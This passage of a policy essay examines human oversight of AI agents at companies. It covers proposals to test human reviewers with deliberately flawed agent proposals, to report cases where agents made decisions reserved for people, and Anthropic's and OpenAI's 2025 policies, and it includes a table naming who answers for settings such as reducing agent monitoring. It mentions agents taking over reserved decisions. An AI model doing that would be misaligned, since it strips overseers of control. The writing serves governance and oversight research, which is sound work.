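A list of decisions reserved for people doesn't show that people actually make them. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose that companies have agents submit deliberately flawed proposals and report how often people override them. Companies would also report every case in which an agent made a reserved decision, how much computing power agents can use on experiments without approval, and how long people take to review and fix a problem after an agent causes it. They would give this information to the government in confidence or publish it in their safety reports.

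So far, companies have committed to much less. Their policies identify the senior staff who still make the most consequential decisions. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, also from 2025, an internal safety group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee.

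These policies name decision-makers but don't rule out agents taking over the decisions later. As agents take on more research, Anthropic is considering a requirement for "human review and approval of certain decisions", but Pistillo and colleagues note that it hasn't said which decisions. They also found no published test of how well either company's human reviewers catch what the automated monitors miss.

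Apollo Research does this kind of testing for both companies, so it would probably benefit from rules that require more of it. But the case for outside checks doesn't depend on Apollo's word. The evaluator METR's assessment at Anthropic, which the paper calls the most extensive independent one so far, was published with most of the decisive evidence redacted.

### Putting names to settings

Most settings don't need a named person just for accountability. An advertiser that sets a poor target loses its own money, which is reason enough to take care. A name matters more when a setting could harm people who didn't choose the risk, depends on a judgement about what the law allows, or loosens a limit on someone else.

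| Decision | Who answers for it | Why that person |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the options desk's position limit | The head of risk | Can lower it again, and doesn't earn the trader's bonus |
| The rule for calculating welfare debts | The department's most senior official | Can withdraw the rule and order a legal review |
| The score below which a bank refuses a loan | The head of lending | Can change it for every customer, unlike the employee who sends the refusal |
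| Reducing the monitoring of AI agents | An executive outside the team that wants to work faster | Can refuse, and gains little from the extra speed |
| Restarting agents after an emergency stop | The manager who gave the original instruction | Can rewrite the instruction if it caused the problem |

The record should include the question the person answered as well as their name. A signature under "Approve the income matching measure" shows very little about what the signer decided. For Robodebt, the question could have been "Is it lawful to claim a debt on the basis of averaged income alone?", with space for a yes or no, the legal advice, the name and the date. Anyone who signed "yes" in February 2015 would have had to explain why lawyers at the Department of Social Services had doubts.
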